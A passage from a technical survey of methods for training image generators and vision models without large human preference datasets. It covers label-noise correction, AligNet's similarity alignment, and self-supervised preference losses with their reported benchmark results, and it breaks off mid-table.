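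One of Pham and colleagues' controls doesn't fit this explanation. They replaced Qwen's labels with human labels and flipped 20% of them at random, which gave the same 80% accuracy. DeDPO then scored only 21.72, below the human labels alone and far below the CLIP run. Pseudo-labels with 80% accuracy should be more useful than coin flips under any explanation, including overfitting. The differences between training runs may be larger than the repeated tests suggest. Repeating the experiment with coin-flip labels and several random choices of the 1,250 labelled pairs would show whether the gain from CLIP is real.

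### Correcting labels without a human sample

Other methods use no trusted human sample and instead make an assumption about how labels go wrong. Conservative DPO assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped at random and softens every label accordingly. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a label of 1 becomes 0.8 and a label of 0 becomes 0.2. The loss for a pair labelled 1 is then lowest at a margin of 1.39, whereas with a hard label it keeps falling as the margin grows. Softening limits the damage from wrong labels but also weakens correct ones.

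Robust DPO removes the bias under the same assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss, which in the notation used here is

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1 - \varepsilon)\,\ell(m_\theta, \tilde z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(m_\theta, 1 - \tilde z)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

where $\tilde z$ is the possibly flipped label. This is the same as training on the target $(\tilde z - \varepsilon)/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. At a flip rate of 0.2, the targets are 1.33 and −0.33. A pair whose true label is 1 gets the first target 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, for an average of exactly 1. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.5 the denominator goes to zero, because random labels contain nothing to recover.

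DeDPO also uses targets outside the range from 0 to 1, but it calculates each one from a human judgement of that pair. Robust DPO applies a single rate, $\varepsilon$, to every pair, so it can't correct an annotator that is reliable about landscapes but often wrong about portraits. It also needs a value for $\varepsilon$. Checking the annotator on 1,250 random human-labelled pairs would estimate the rate to within about two percentage points, but a developer with those labels could use them for DeDPO's correction instead.

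Pham and colleagues compared DeDPO with three methods that don't use a human reference sample: conservative DPO; IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one; and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains against unfavourable reweightings of the data. The scores are PickScores for SD1.5 on FiFA-5K.

| Source of machine labels | DRO | Conservative DPO | IPO | Naive mixing | DeDPO |
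|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21.63 | 21.64 | 21.52 | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| Human labels, 20% flipped | 21.66 | 21.62 | 21.51 | 21.49 | 21.72 |

All three methods beat naive mixing when the label errors are random flips, which Pham and colleagues consider the ideal setting for these methods, but they do worse than naive mixing with Qwen's labels. Qwen's errors follow patterns, and none of the three methods has any information about those patterns.

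Two papers from mid-2026, both tested only on language models, try to judge each label separately, again without trusted human labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each recorded preference as possibly correct, flipped or a tie, and uses the model's own margin to weight the three possibilities. The model trains on a pair as labelled if the label looks correct, with the preference reversed if it looks flipped, and towards a margin of zero if the pair looks like a tie. Training starts with ordinary DPO and adds these corrections only once the margins are somewhat informative.

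PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, and the next-best method won 55.5%. The lead was smaller in one check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, where PLC-DPO won 56.75% on AlpacaEval 2 and the next-highest win rate was 56.50%.

Cho and colleagues subtract the running average from each margin before using it as evidence, so a label the model agrees with can still be treated as suspect. A positive margin means that the model agrees with the label, but if the average margin is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a margin of 0.5 is 1.5 standard deviations below average and counts as evidence that the label is flipped. More seriously, a model can learn an annotator's consistent mistakes, and the wrong labels then have large positive margins and look correct.

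Qu and colleagues give each pair a learned weight. In the example at the start of this section, people prefer $x^1$ in 60% of pairs, but the average label is 0.75. Halving the weight of every label in favour of $x^1$ would restore the correct ratio, since $0.375 : 0.25$ equals $0.6 : 0.4$. Qu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training can find such weights if a second dataset with clean preferences guides it.

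Because clean data may not be available, the method uses a consistency test instead. It translates each prompt from English to Chinese and back, then adjusts the weights so that the model prefers the same answer for both versions. A model with a consistent bias would pass this test. The experiments used randomly flipped labels, so they don't show how the method handles an annotator whose mistakes depend on the content.

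## Matching image representations to human similarity judgements

Researchers align vision models with human judgements about which images are alike, because these models don't generate images for people to choose between. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes AligNet, the best-developed example. In AligNet, a large network learns from human similarity judgements and then produces pseudo-labels for training other networks.

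### The odd-one-out task

In this task, a person sees three images and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. Someone who sees a violin, a cello and a table and picks the table has also chosen the violin and cello as the most similar pair.

A network's answer comes from its feature vectors. Let $S_{ij} = x_i^\top x_j$ be the inner product of the vectors for images $i$ and $j$. The pair with the highest value counts as the most similar, and the third image is the odd one out. A softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities:

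$$q(\{i,j\}) = \frac{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau) + \exp(S_{ik}/\tau) + \exp(S_{jk}/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how even the probabilities are. This is the Bradley-Terry rule with three options instead of two. (Some studies, such as *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024), use cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors.)

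Suppose $\tau$ is 1 and the similarities are 3 for violin and table, 2 for violin and cello, and 1 for cello and table. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network picks the cello as the odd one out. If a person picks the table, the loss is $-\ln 0.245$, or about 1.41, and training raises the similarity of violin and cello relative to the other two pairs.

AligNet's human judgements come from THINGS, a database of object photographs. Its 1,854 categories are concrete English nouns (*Human alignment of neural network representations*, 2022), and the odd-one-out task uses one photograph of each. 12,340 people gave 4.7 million answers, covering only about 0.4% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of photographs.

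The triplets are random, so many have no obvious answer. A spoon, a cactus and a bicycle could be grouped in several sensible ways. To measure disagreement, the dataset's makers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. They estimated that the best possible predictor would match people's answers only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

### Earlier linear methods

The AligNet group first measured how well existing networks did on this task and found that training data and objective mattered much more than architecture. The original features of ViT-L, a large network trained on ImageNet categories, match people's THINGS answers only 34.8% of the time, barely above chance. DINOv2 reaches 51.2%.

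Their first remedy was to freeze the network and fit an affine map, $x' = Wx + b$, so that the softmax gave high probability to people's answers. This improved agreement but could make the features worse for other tasks. A map fitted to 1,854 photographs may shrink differences that those photographs didn't cover, such as those between two breeds of dog.

A 2023 method called gLocal added a second loss term that keeps images close to their original neighbours. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), gLocal maintained or slightly improved performance on other tasks, while simpler maps lowered it. The trade-off was slightly less agreement with human judgements.

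### How AligNet trains its students

AligNet first fits an affine map on the features of a teacher, a large version of SigLIP. The teacher has 1,152 features per image, so the map's matrix $W$ has about 1.3 million entries.

A person's answer doesn't show how close the decision was. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore fit a Bayesian model, VICE, to the THINGS answers. For each object, VICE learns a mean and a variance on every dimension of a new feature space. Fifty random draws from these distributions give 50 sets of probabilities for a triplet, and their average, $p^*$, is the teacher's target. With $q$ for the teacher's own probabilities, the objective is

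$$\min_{W,\,b}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*_s \,\|\, q_s\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \big\| W - \bar w I \big\|_F^2$$

The first term is zero when the teacher's probabilities equal the targets. In the second term, $\bar w$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty pulls $W$ towards a multiple of the identity, which would rescale all distances equally and leave every image's nearest neighbours unchanged. The fitted map raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

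The second step is choosing which images to compare. The teacher converts the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet into vectors, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts them into 500 groups. Each new triplet has two photographs from one group and one from another. Students trained on completely random triplets, which would nearly always show three unrelated things, did consistently worse. Using ImageNet's human category labels instead of the clusters made almost no difference.

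The teacher then labels 10 million of these triplets with three probabilities each. Finally, each student trains to reproduce them. Write $S'_s$ for the teacher's three similarities on triplet $s$, $S_s$ for the student's, $\theta$ for the student's weights and $\theta^*$ for their values before this training. For a batch of $B$ triplets, the student minimises

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{softmax}(S'_s/\tau') \,\Big\|\, \text{softmax}(S_s/\tau)\Big) \;+\; \lambda\, \|\theta - \theta^*\|^2$$

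with $\tau' = 1$ and $\tau = 100$. The penalty keeps the student close to its pretrained weights and so preserves much of what it already represents. The students included DINO and DINOv2, a smaller SigLIP, an image-captioning network called CapPa, and three sizes of a network trained on ImageNet categories (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L).

AligNet has only about 2.1 machine-labelled triplets for each human judgement. It also uses more than five times as many human judgements as Pick-a-Pic v2 has training pairs, so it is weak evidence about what a few thousand labels could achieve. The teacher mainly extended the judgements from 1,854 photographs to more than a million.

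That wider range of images seems to help. In a 2024 preprint with the same title, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained DINO and the smaller SigLIP directly on the THINGS answers. In almost every configuration, the resulting models classified ImageNet photographs from one example per category less accurately than the original models. They also matched human judgements on THINGS less well than the AligNet versions did, which suggests overfitting, although the AligNet runs also used softer labels and cluster-based triplets.

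Most of the improvement in one-example classification remained when the researchers used a hundredth as many triplets or images. They did not vary the number of human judgements used to align the teacher, so the experiments don't show how many are needed.

### Agreement with people on Levels

To test the students on new judgements, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people. Five people judged each triplet, and the triplets were of three types:

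- Coarse-grained triplets show three different categories. One person's answer matched the majority of the others 61.9% of the time.
- Fine-grained triplets show three images of the same category, and the corresponding agreement was 65.9%.
- Class-boundary triplets show two images of one category and one of another, and agreement was 89.2%.

The table shows how often a model's answer matched the majority. "Unaligned teacher" is a control in which the student had the same training, but from a teacher that had learned nothing from THINGS. "Linear map" applies the same kind of affine map the teacher uses to the student's own frozen features, without pseudo-labels.

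| Triplets and student | Original | Unaligned teacher | Linear map | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, ViT-B | 36.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| Coarse, DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| Coarse, SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |
| Fine, ViT-B | 46.0% | 57.0% | 42.7% | 60.0% |
| Fine, DINOv2 | 57.7% | 55.3% | 55.7% | 62.2% |
| Fine, SigLIP | 53.4% | 57.4% | 57.7% | 60.9% |
| Boundary, ViT-B | 88.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
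| Boundary, DINOv2 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| Boundary, SigLIP | 82.0% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 93.8% |

AligNet improved the results in every row of the table, but how much the human judgements contributed varied by model. For ViT-B, the unaligned teacher alone accounted for 20 of the 32 points gained on coarse-grained triplets and 11 of the 14 gained on fine-grained ones. DINOv2 got worse with the unaligned teacher at all three levels, so its improvement depended on the human data.

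The pseudo-labels added little to coarse-grained agreement for DINOv2 and SigLIP, since a linear map alone achieved most or nearly all of the gain. They mattered more on fine-grained triplets, where the linear map made DINOv2 two points worse than the original and AligNet made it 4.5 points better.

On coarse-grained and class-boundary triplets, the AligNet models also matched people's answers more often than people matched each other's. This doesn't make them better judges than people, because a model can beat the human score simply by always giving the most common answer. Suppose 60% of people would choose one answer to a triplet and 40% another. A model that always gives the more popular answer matches the majority of five people 68% of the time. An individual matches the majority of four others about 53% of the time, if ties are broken at random.

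Training on far more text about objects didn't make up the difference for general vision-language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 61.3% on both coarse-grained and fine-grained triplets and 89.9% on those at class boundaries.

AligNet also made the models' uncertainty match people's more closely. People take longer to judge harder triplets, and on coarse-grained triplets the correlation between their response times and model uncertainty rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18 before.

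### Effects on other tasks

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether the new features were useful for ordinary classification by training a linear classifier on one labelled photograph per category. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases across ten datasets and four models. DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at identifying cat and dog breeds. With ten photographs per category, the average gain was 2.4 points for the small ViT-S and 8.3 points for the larger ViT-L.

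Most of the one-example gain came from the teacher's features and the training procedure. Students of the unaligned teacher scored much closer to the AligNet students than the original models did. Adding the human judgements improved scores further, by a small but statistically significant amount.

AligNet also helped when the test images came from different subcategories than the training images. On BREEDS, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. Every model improved on all four versions of this test. But BREEDS takes its categories from ImageNet, so the AligNet triplets probably included photographs of the breeds that the classifier had not seen.

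Accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 points on another test, ImageNet-A, which collects natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Average gains were under two points on blurred or noisy photographs and on drawings and sculptures, and SigLIP got slightly worse on both. In these robustness tests, the researchers compared the aligned models only with the original models, not with the unaligned-teacher control, so the share of the gains due to human judgements is unknown.

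People can also judge similarity by appearance instead of category. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned several networks with LoRA on NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 triplets of generated images. Each triplet has a reference image and two variations with roughly the same subject that differ in things like pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. The dataset keeps only triplets for which six to ten people unanimously picked one variation as closer to the reference. Training uses a triplet loss like HERO's. Here the loss is zero when the variation people picked has a cosine similarity to the reference at least 0.05 higher than the other variation's.

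Fine-tuning on this much smaller dataset improved performance on several tasks that the dataset wasn't designed for. The fine-tuned networks beat the originals in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting objects and 27 of 36 on estimating depth. The researchers suspect that counting improved because the images in many NIGHTS triplets differ in how many objects they show.

Fine-tuning helped networks divide images into labelled regions in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the four where it hurt all used DINOv2. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's pretraining had already adapted its features to some of the test datasets, including street scenes from Cityscapes, and that training on generated images partly undid this. They also report that fine-tuned networks did worse on some tasks with natural photographs where the original networks were already strong.

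Training on judgements about layout and appearance, as in NIGHTS, improved general performance more than training on judgements about tiny distortions or broad categories. This fits the poor results of training students directly on THINGS, whose judgements mostly concern broad categories.

Matching people's categories might also make a network's features easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that networks whose coarse-grained similarities match people's tend to have more interpretable features, but it doesn't find the same relationship for fine-grained similarities. This is a correlation across existing networks, so it doesn't establish that training on similarity judgements would make features more interpretable.

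In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked people to predict where a feature would respond in a new image. People found this easier for networks trained on category labels than for self-supervised ones. Yet on Levels, the category-trained ViT-B agreed much less with human coarse-grained similarity judgements than the self-supervised DINOv2 did. The correlation between interpretability and agreement with human similarity judgements may therefore depend on which networks and similarity measures a study includes.

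### What students inherit from the teacher

The Levels results suggest that students reproduce much of the teacher's similarity judgements. On coarse-grained triplets, the unaligned teacher scored 50.2%, and training on its labels lowered DINOv2's score from 57.4% to 49.4%. The aligned teacher scored 68.0%, and all seven students trained on its labels scored between 65.7% and 68.6%.

Students with equal scores may still make different mistakes. But Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that the students' representations became much more similar to each other, so a vote among them would probably cancel fewer errors than the votes between CLIP and DINOv2 that Zhang and colleagues used for pseudo-labelling.

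The students did not copy the aligned teacher completely. On fine-grained triplets, every student matched human judgements better than the teacher, which scored 58.9%. The penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights may have helped students keep distinctions that the teacher represented poorly.

The human judgements could introduce some errors. THINGS has one photograph per object and leaves out scenes and anything without a simple English name. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that it also covers animals and vehicles better than fruit, furniture and vegetables. In separate tests within each category, AligNet clearly improved agreement for animals and cars but not for the other three.

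Soft labels also combine everyone's answers into one distribution. If 60% of people group objects by use and 40% by material, the target is a 60/40 split for everyone. A model trained on it can't represent that some people consistently group by use and others by material. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgements may vary between individuals and cultures.

Other errors could come from the teacher's image-text pretraining. SigLIP's features may be weak on distinctions that captions rarely mention, and more human judgements would not fix that while the teacher stayed frozen. The teacher also forms the clusters, so its features influence both the questions and the answers in the students' training data.

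The sources of the tests' data limit how well they can reveal such errors. The THINGS test mostly recombines photographs that the teacher was fitted to. Levels has new human judgements, but its images, like those in the students' triplets, come from ImageNet. Its participants were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 50 on a crowdsourcing site, so it would probably miss errors that this group shares with the people who gave the THINGS judgements.

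The researchers also compared the models with older human judgements not used in training. For one set, 20 people had arranged 118 photographs on a screen so that similar objects were close together. The correlation between DINOv2's similarities and these people's judgements rose from 0.49 to 0.74 with AligNet, against 0.52 with the unaligned teacher.

In a final check, 49 new participants rated the similarity of 200 pairs of images, each pair from a single category. These were pairs where the human data had changed ViT-B most, so the AligNet and unaligned-teacher versions gave them very different similarity scores. The participants' ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the AligNet version and −0.12 with the unaligned-teacher version. However, the instructions told participants to ignore superficial visual features and judge the content. The unaligned-teacher version seemed to separate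 images by colour and style, so its correlation might have been higher if participants had been asked about appearance.

### Similarity is not approval

Matching human similarity judgements is a much narrower goal than alignment with what people want. An odd-one-out answer shows that two objects seem related, but not whether anyone likes them or would want a generator to draw them. A vision model could group weapons exactly as people do and still be used in a system that produces images its users find unacceptable.

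Human similarity judgements can include associations that people would reject on reflection. If the participants associate certain jobs with men, a model that matches their judgements perfectly will reproduce that association. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgement has flaws and contradictions, and that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable.

The two goals may also need different features. AligNet tends to move images of the same category closer together, whatever their style. But a preference pair often shows the same subject twice, and people choose between the images by colour, composition or detail. To predict those choices, a linear head needs features that preserve these differences. AligNet might therefore make a vision model worse at predicting preferences while bringing its similarity judgements closer to people's. Its published tests don't cover this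 possibility.

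## Training generators on self-supervised signals instead of preferences

People have to label preference pairs because nobody knows in advance which image is better. If a developer builds each pair so that the better image is known beforehand, the usual losses can train a generator without anyone comparing images. Most of these methods pair an image that is probably good with one that is probably worse. Each replaces human judgement with an assumption about why the first image is better.

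### The generator's own images as losers

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, assume that the images in a chosen dataset are better than those the generator currently makes for the same prompts. Their method, SPIN-Diffusion, works in rounds. An earlier copy of the generator, with weights $\theta_k$, makes an image $x'$ for each prompt $c$, and this image is the loser against the dataset's own image $x$. In its general form, the loss is

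$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\, \ell\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_{\theta_k}(x \mid c)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(x' \mid c)}{p_{\theta_k}(x' \mid c)}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is a convex function that falls as its argument grows. With $\ell(u) = -\log \sigma(u)$, this is the DPO loss, except that the earlier copy supplies the losing images and also serves as the reference model. After each round, the newly trained generator becomes the earlier copy for the next one. Like Diffusion-DPO, SPIN-Diffusion replaces the image probabilities with quantities from single denoising steps.

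Training reaches its end point when the generator's images have the same distribution as the dataset's, because $x$ and $x'$ are then interchangeable and no change to the weights lowers the expected loss. The loss can therefore train the generator to match the dataset, but not to surpass it.

Yuan and colleagues used SPIN-Diffusion to train SD1.5 on only the winning images from Pick-a-Pic. After three rounds, the new model's images scored higher than the original model's 79.8% of the time on PickScore and 88.4% of the time on an aesthetics scorer. SPIN-Diffusion overtook Diffusion-DPO, which also trains on the losing images, in the second round. However, PickScore was itself trained on Pick-a-Pic, so its scores are weak evidence of improvement.

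Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, object that SPIN-Diffusion's separate rounds need careful tuning. Their method, Diffusion-DRO, keeps the same assumption but generates new losing images throughout a single run. At its core is the loss

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|\bar\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(\bar x_t, t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\phi(x_t, t, c)\|^2 \,\right]$$

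The first term is ordinary denoising training on a good image $\bar x$ with added noise $\bar\epsilon$. In the second term, $x_t$ is a noisy image from a recent copy of the generator, with weights $\theta$. The loss falls as the new model's prediction moves away from that copy's prediction. The two predictions can move apart without limit, so Diffusion-DRO stops training on a pair once the good image is ahead by a set margin.

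### Degraded images as losers

A developer can also make the losing image from the winning one. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Direct Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, assume that a good image becomes worse if a program damages it or breaks its match with the prompt. Their preprint, *SUDO* (2025), gives the loss. Writing $D(x)$ for the degraded image and $r_t$ for the denoising improvement over the reference model, as in Diffusion-DPO, it is

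$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma\Big(C\,\big(r_t(x) - r_t(D(x))\big)\Big), \qquad C = 2500$$

The first half is ordinary fine-tuning on the good image, and the second is Diffusion-DPO with an artificial loser.

Peng and colleagues compared three ways to degrade an image. One blurs it by shrinking it to a quarter of its size and enlarging it again. Another cuts it into an 8 by 8 grid and swaps two cells. The third replaces it with a random image from the dataset, which will almost never fit the prompt. The good images were again Pick-a-Pic's winners. The table shows average scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

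| Training | SD1.5, PickScore | SD1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.57 | −0.15 | 22.10 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning on winners only | 21.10 | 0.45 | 21.48 | 0.31 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.91 | 0.04 | 22.57 | 0.81 |
| Random images as losers | 21.23 | 0.71 | 22.34 | 1.04 |
| Blurred images as losers | 20.80 | 0.04 | not tested | not tested |
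| Swapped cells as losers | 20.85 | 0.24 | not tested | not tested |

On SD1.5, most of the improvement comes from training on good images, since fine-tuning on the winners alone gives 0.53 of the 0.66 points gained on PickScore. The same fine-tuning makes SDXL worse. Peng and colleagues point out that Pick-a-Pic's images came from SDXL and weaker generators, so the assumption that the dataset's images are better than the model's no longer holds. Training with random losers still improved SDXL. The published claim that the method outperforms ordinary DPO holds for SD1.5 in this table, but on SDXL it depends on the scorer.

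Using damaged copies of the winner as losers worked worse than using no losers. This is probably because the generator never makes images with this kind of damage, so it can widen the margin between winner and loser by denoising the damaged copies badly, without getting better at good images. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Diffusion-SDPO* that when a generator gets much worse at denoising the losing images, it can also get worse at denoising the winning ones.

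Random losers teach something narrower than preference. They come from the same dataset as the winners, so the two groups look equally good on average and differ only in whether they fit the prompt. Let $p(x \mid c)$ be the probability of image $x$ among winners for prompt $c$, and $p(x)$ its probability in the whole dataset. If one of two images is the winner and the other a random draw, the odds that it is $a$ and not $b$ are

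$$\frac{p(a \mid c)\, p(b)}{p(b \mid c)\, p(a)}$$

The Bradley-Terry score that fits these odds is $\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x)$, plus a constant for each prompt. It measures how much more common an image is with this prompt than in general, so a quality that is equally common with every prompt does not raise the score.

The aesthetics score on SD1.5 nevertheless rose from 5.32 to 5.64, and it reached 5.62 without the fine-tuning term. This may be because many Pick-a-Pic prompts include style phrases such as "sharp focus" and "trending on artstation", so a generator that follows the prompts more closely would also get higher aesthetics scores.

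### A discriminator on DINO features

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed loser with a scorer that keeps learning. They assume that an image is good if a network cannot distinguish it from good reference images. Their method, Adv-GRPO, puts a small classification head $h$ on frozen DINOv2 features. The head resembles the one in Yang and colleagues' DiT-Reward, which is trained on a generator's features, but it learns from whether each image is generated or a reference, without preference pairs.

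DINOv2 gives one vector $f$ for the whole image and one for each small patch. The head is a discriminator, which means that it learns to give high scores to reference images $x_r$ and low scores to generated ones $x_g$:

$$L(h) = \mathbb{E}\,\max\big(0,\, 1 - h(f(x_r))\big) + \mathbb{E}\,\max\big(0,\, 1 + h(f(x_g))\big)$$

An image stops contributing to the loss once it is on the right side by a margin of 1. The same loss applies to a random selection $S$ of $n$ patches, with vectors $f_j$. The reward for a generated image is then

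$$R(x) = 0.7\, h(f(x)) + 0.3\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \in S} h(f_j(x))$$

The whole-image vector mostly reflects content and structure, and the patches reflect texture and detail.

The generator, Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), makes 16 images for each prompt. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to images with above-average rewards. The discriminator keeps training too, with ten updates for every generator update, so a trick that gets a high reward at one point may soon stop working.

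A simpler use of DINO would reward each generated image for the cosine similarity between its vector and that of a reference image for the same prompt, but this would also penalise harmless differences. If the reference shows a dog on the left of a lawn and the generator puts an equally good dog on the right, the similarity may fall. A discriminator is trained on many reference and generated images, so a dog's position doesn't help it separate the two groups if dogs appear on either side in both. If only the generated dogs have smeared fur, the discriminator can use the fur to tell the groups apart, and the reward pushes the generator to fix it.

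For the human evaluation, 12 expert raters compared images from two models on 100 prompts for each reward setting. They chose the better image separately for aesthetics, quality and match to the prompt. Mao and colleagues count 12,000 judgements over ten comparisons. With the DINO discriminator as the reward, the results were:

- Against the original SD3, the trained model won on all three criteria, including 72.4% of judgements on aesthetics.
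- Against a model trained on plain DINO similarity, it won 75.2% on aesthetics and 66.3% on quality.
- Against a model trained on PickScore, it won 93.5% on quality.
- Against a model fine-tuned directly on the reference images, it won more than 70% on both aesthetics and quality.

The model trained on PickScore averaged 22.82 on PickScore and the DINO-trained model averaged 21.90, yet raters overwhelmingly thought the DINO-trained model's images had better quality, which suggests severe reward over-optimisation. The DINO-trained model also beat fine-tuning, which shows that the discriminator adds something beyond access to good examples.

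Mao and colleagues also combined reference images with existing rewards. In one version, they used PickScore as the discriminator and trained it against the references whenever the generated images had a higher average score. This version had a 70.0% win rate on quality against ordinary PickScore training. Another version rewarded both legible text in the image and CLIP similarity to a reference. Its win rate was 85.3% on aesthetics against training on the text reward alone, and 77.6% on prompt match against the original SD3.

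The paper's appendix describes a smaller evaluation, with three raters per question and 300 annotations. If each comparison had 300 judgements, a true 50% win rate would rarely give a result above 56%, so the main results would still hold. With only 30 judgements per comparison, the 66.3% result could be due to chance.

The DINO reward doesn't use the prompt, so an image that resembled the references could score well even if it didn't match the prompt. SD3's GenEval score still rose from 0.61 to 0.69. GenEval checks whether images contain the requested objects with the right attributes. Better-formed objects may be easier for the test to recognise, or the generator may have learned patterns from the references that help it follow prompts.

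Another image generator, Qwen-Image, made those references, eight for each prompt. The experiment therefore transfers Qwen-Image's qualities to SD3, with DINO features helping to detect the differences. Any human preferences that shaped Qwen-Image's outputs can also affect SD3.

Later work has adapted the approach. *AdvDMD* (2026) uses a discriminator as the reward for generators that need only a few denoising steps. *PromptEcho* (2026) drops the reference images and bases its reward on a vision-language model's prediction loss. It assumes that an image is faithful to the prompt if the model can easily predict the right text from it. Win rates on a test of detailed prompts rose by 26.8 and 16.2 percentage points for two recent generators. The assumption doesn't address which of two faithful images people would prefer.

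### Photographs as winners

*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng et al., 2026) argues that human labels on generated images limit what a generator can learn. Even the preferred image in a Pick-a-Pic pair often has distorted details or unnatural colours. The label records only which image is better, so when both are flawed, the pair contains no example of a good picture. Reward models trained on such pairs have the same weakness. In the paper's tests, generators trained on these rewards got higher preference scores but produced images that were more uniform in style.

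They therefore use professional photographs as winners. The assumption is that a photograph is better than a copy in which a weak generator has redrawn the main subject. The photographs come from HPDv3, whose makers collected them from photography platforms and filtered them for looks. An automatic procedure turns them into pairs:

1. Start with 25,096 photographs and keep the 10,475 that are more colourful than average.
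2. Find the most eye-catching region of each photograph and have an SD1.5 inpainting model redraw it from the caption.
3. Keep a pair only if PickScore rates the photograph at least 0.02 above the redrawn copy, which leaves 4,041 pairs.
4. Keep the 512 pairs whose photographs have the highest PickScores.

The generator first trains on the photographs with the Diffusion-DRO loss, which contrasts them with images it currently generates. It then trains on the 512 pairs with Diffusion-DPO. The table shows results for SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts and for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5M) on DrawBench, another prompt set. DeQA measures image quality.

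| Model and training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, original | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| SD1.5, first stage only | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| SD1.5, second stage only | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| SD1.5, both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| SD3.5M, original | 22.42 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| SD3.5M, Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 22.70 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
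| SD3.5M, both stages | 22.80 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

With 512 pairs, the method matches or beats Diffusion-DPO on all three measures. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favour because PickScore was also used to help choose the pairs. HPSv3 was trained partly on HPDv3, the collection that contains the photographs, so it may favour their style. DeQA is more independent, and SD3.5M's DeQA score fell slightly after training on human labels but rose after training on the photographs.

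The two stages seem to improve different things. The first stage, which moves the generator towards the chosen photographs, adds 0.05 points on DeQA and 0.85 on HPSv3 when used alone. Contrasting intact images with damaged, redrawn copies adds 0.23 on DeQA but only 0.13 on HPSv3 when used alone. Together, the stages add 0.26 on DeQA and 1.35 on HPSv3. Most of the gain in predicted preference therefore comes from the first stage, and the contrast with damaged copies mainly reduces visible flaws.

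Chen and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare images for 60 prompts, including 15 for anime and 15 for concept art. In each of these two styles, the majority preferred the new SD3.5M to the original on 11 prompts. Chance alone would produce at least 22 wins out of 30 less than 1% of the time, so the gains from using photographs seem to extend beyond photorealism. Against Diffusion-DPO, the new model won on 19 of the 30 prompts, and chance would do at least as well about 10% of the time.

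### Reference images as human supervision

Every method that trains on good images needs someone to decide which images are good, so a reference set is in effect a labelled set in which every label is positive. SPIN-Diffusion and Self-Supervised DPO leave out Pick-a-Pic's losing images, but a person still chose each winner. Peng and colleagues' NeurIPS slides describe the winning image as one that "satisfies human-aligned quality criteria", which is the judgement preference labels were meant to supply.

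One of Chen and colleagues' own experiments shows how much this choice matters. They repeated the training on SD1.5 with different winners:

| Source of the winning images | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
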